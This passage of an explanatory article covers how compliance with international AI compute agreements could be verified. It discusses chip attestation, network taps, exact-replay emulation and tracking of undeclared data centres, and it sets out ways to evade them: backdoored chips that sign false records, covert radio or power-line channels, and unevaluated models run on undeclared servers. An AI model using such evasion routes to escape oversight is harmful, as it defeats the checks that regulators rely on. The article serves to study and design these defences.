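| Interviews | Staff who give something away | Some people lie well |
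| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Others can't easily check the findings |

Attestation belongs to the first layer. Baker and colleagues think it could eventually provide the most precise evidence, because other methods have to infer a chip's activity from outside. But its security worries them most, because the chip that does the work also signs the record of it, and commercial pressure favours speed over protection. A designer or manufacturer working with the suspect government could also build in a backdoor that makes the chip sign false records.

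The problem also arises outside treaties. Google, like Apple, designs chips for its own data centres, so an attestation from one of its TPUs would give little extra assurance to someone who distrusts Google.

Baker and colleagues outline a remedy in which the designer discloses the chip's design and the verifier examines it for backdoors. Inspectors would then take apart a random sample of chips, layer by layer, and scan each layer to confirm that it matched the design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers with features a few nanometres across, so Baker and colleagues suggest scanning many layers at once, or only the part of the chip that handles security. If the chips turned out to be unsafe, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

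Cankaya thinks the field should give much lower priority to chips that two rivals could both trust. The draft cites a demonstrated backdoor that alters the chemical treatment of the silicon without adding circuitry and is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. It also points to nuclear arms control, where three decades of work produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips.

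Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that scanning could reveal some subtle backdoors, but this may not apply to the type Cankaya describes. They accept that existing chips might be secure enough, and that better ones are feasible over a longer period. For an agreement that has to start soon, both works favour monitoring devices outside the AI chips. For a customer mainly worried about being served a cheaper model, trusting Intel or Nvidia is much less risky, since neither has an obvious reason to help an API company cheat.

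### Leaks, rounding and time to build

A prover would have to let devices made by its rival handle its weights and its customers' messages. Cankaya mainly protects the prover by giving it a copy of everything those devices send. The prover also receives each signal and retransmits it with its own equipment, which removes information hidden in the light or the timing. But a device could still leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, so the two sides would have to agree on a maximum number of faults. Cankaya considers even a few leaked bits significant in the evaluation room. The room can be as small as three racks, but putting one in every data centre creates many places to guard, and sharing one means moving secrets between sites.

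The prover might also smuggle results out past the taps, for instance by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold such channels below kilobits a second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, sending a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years, but the channel could carry about 11 megabytes of text a day. That is a tiny fraction of what a few hundred GPUs can generate, though a banned use may need only a few pages.

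Rounding differences are a bigger problem here than in an ordinary audit. A tolerance that allows for them also gives a cheater room to hide information in the output, and different evaluating computers may produce different verdicts on an honest result. Cankaya addresses this with exact replay. The prover records the type of chip, the precise weights, how it split the model across chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together at each step. The evaluator then reproduces the original order of additions in software, so it doesn't need identical hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a Qwen model with four billion weights, using an emulator not yet optimised for speed.

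Emulation may be fast enough to check a small sample of requests. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees estimated that fully emulating an AI chip takes about 10,000 times as much computation as using it. At that rate, replaying one request in 1.6 million would take about 0.6% as much computation as the fleet uses. An emulator that reproduced only the rounding might need less. Accounting for the rest of the traffic, such as file transfers and administrators' logins, may be harder, and Cankaya leaves open how to do it.

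Cankaya wants a system that could go into service within weeks or months and would cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Most of the parts exist, and stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps. According to the draft, a treaty would require a fixed-circuit version of the filter that strips hidden signals from network traffic, but nobody has built one yet. The draft also leaves out how to install the system securely.

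Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers can be evaded until research makes substantial progress. Monitoring every chip closely could require millions of devices. In early 2025, they found that little or no work was being done on most of the specific problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but automation may leave fewer people who know enough to report a violation.

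### Machines that nobody declared

All these methods apply only to a known set of machines. Attestation covers the server that answers the caller, and Cankaya's taps cover the servers behind the taps. A developer could attest its public endpoint correctly while its own staff, or a favoured customer, used an unevaluated model in another building. The endpoint's quotes would be genuine but would not cover the other servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an Oxford design for a network tap that doesn't depend on a mutually trusted processor, explicitly excludes undeclared computing resources from its scope.

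Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem. Their main technical suggestion is to track random samples of AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed, checking where they are and who owns them. Inspectors could also visit suspicious sites found through satellite images, suppliers' records or tips from staff. An owner can put a data centre underground or underwater, or spread the work over many small sites, but these options tend to involve more contractors who might talk.

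Chips that companies bought before tracking began are harder to account for, and Baker and colleagues would probably exempt people who own only a few. They also note that a given level of AI capability takes less computing power over time. The number of chips a cheater needs to hide therefore keeps falling.
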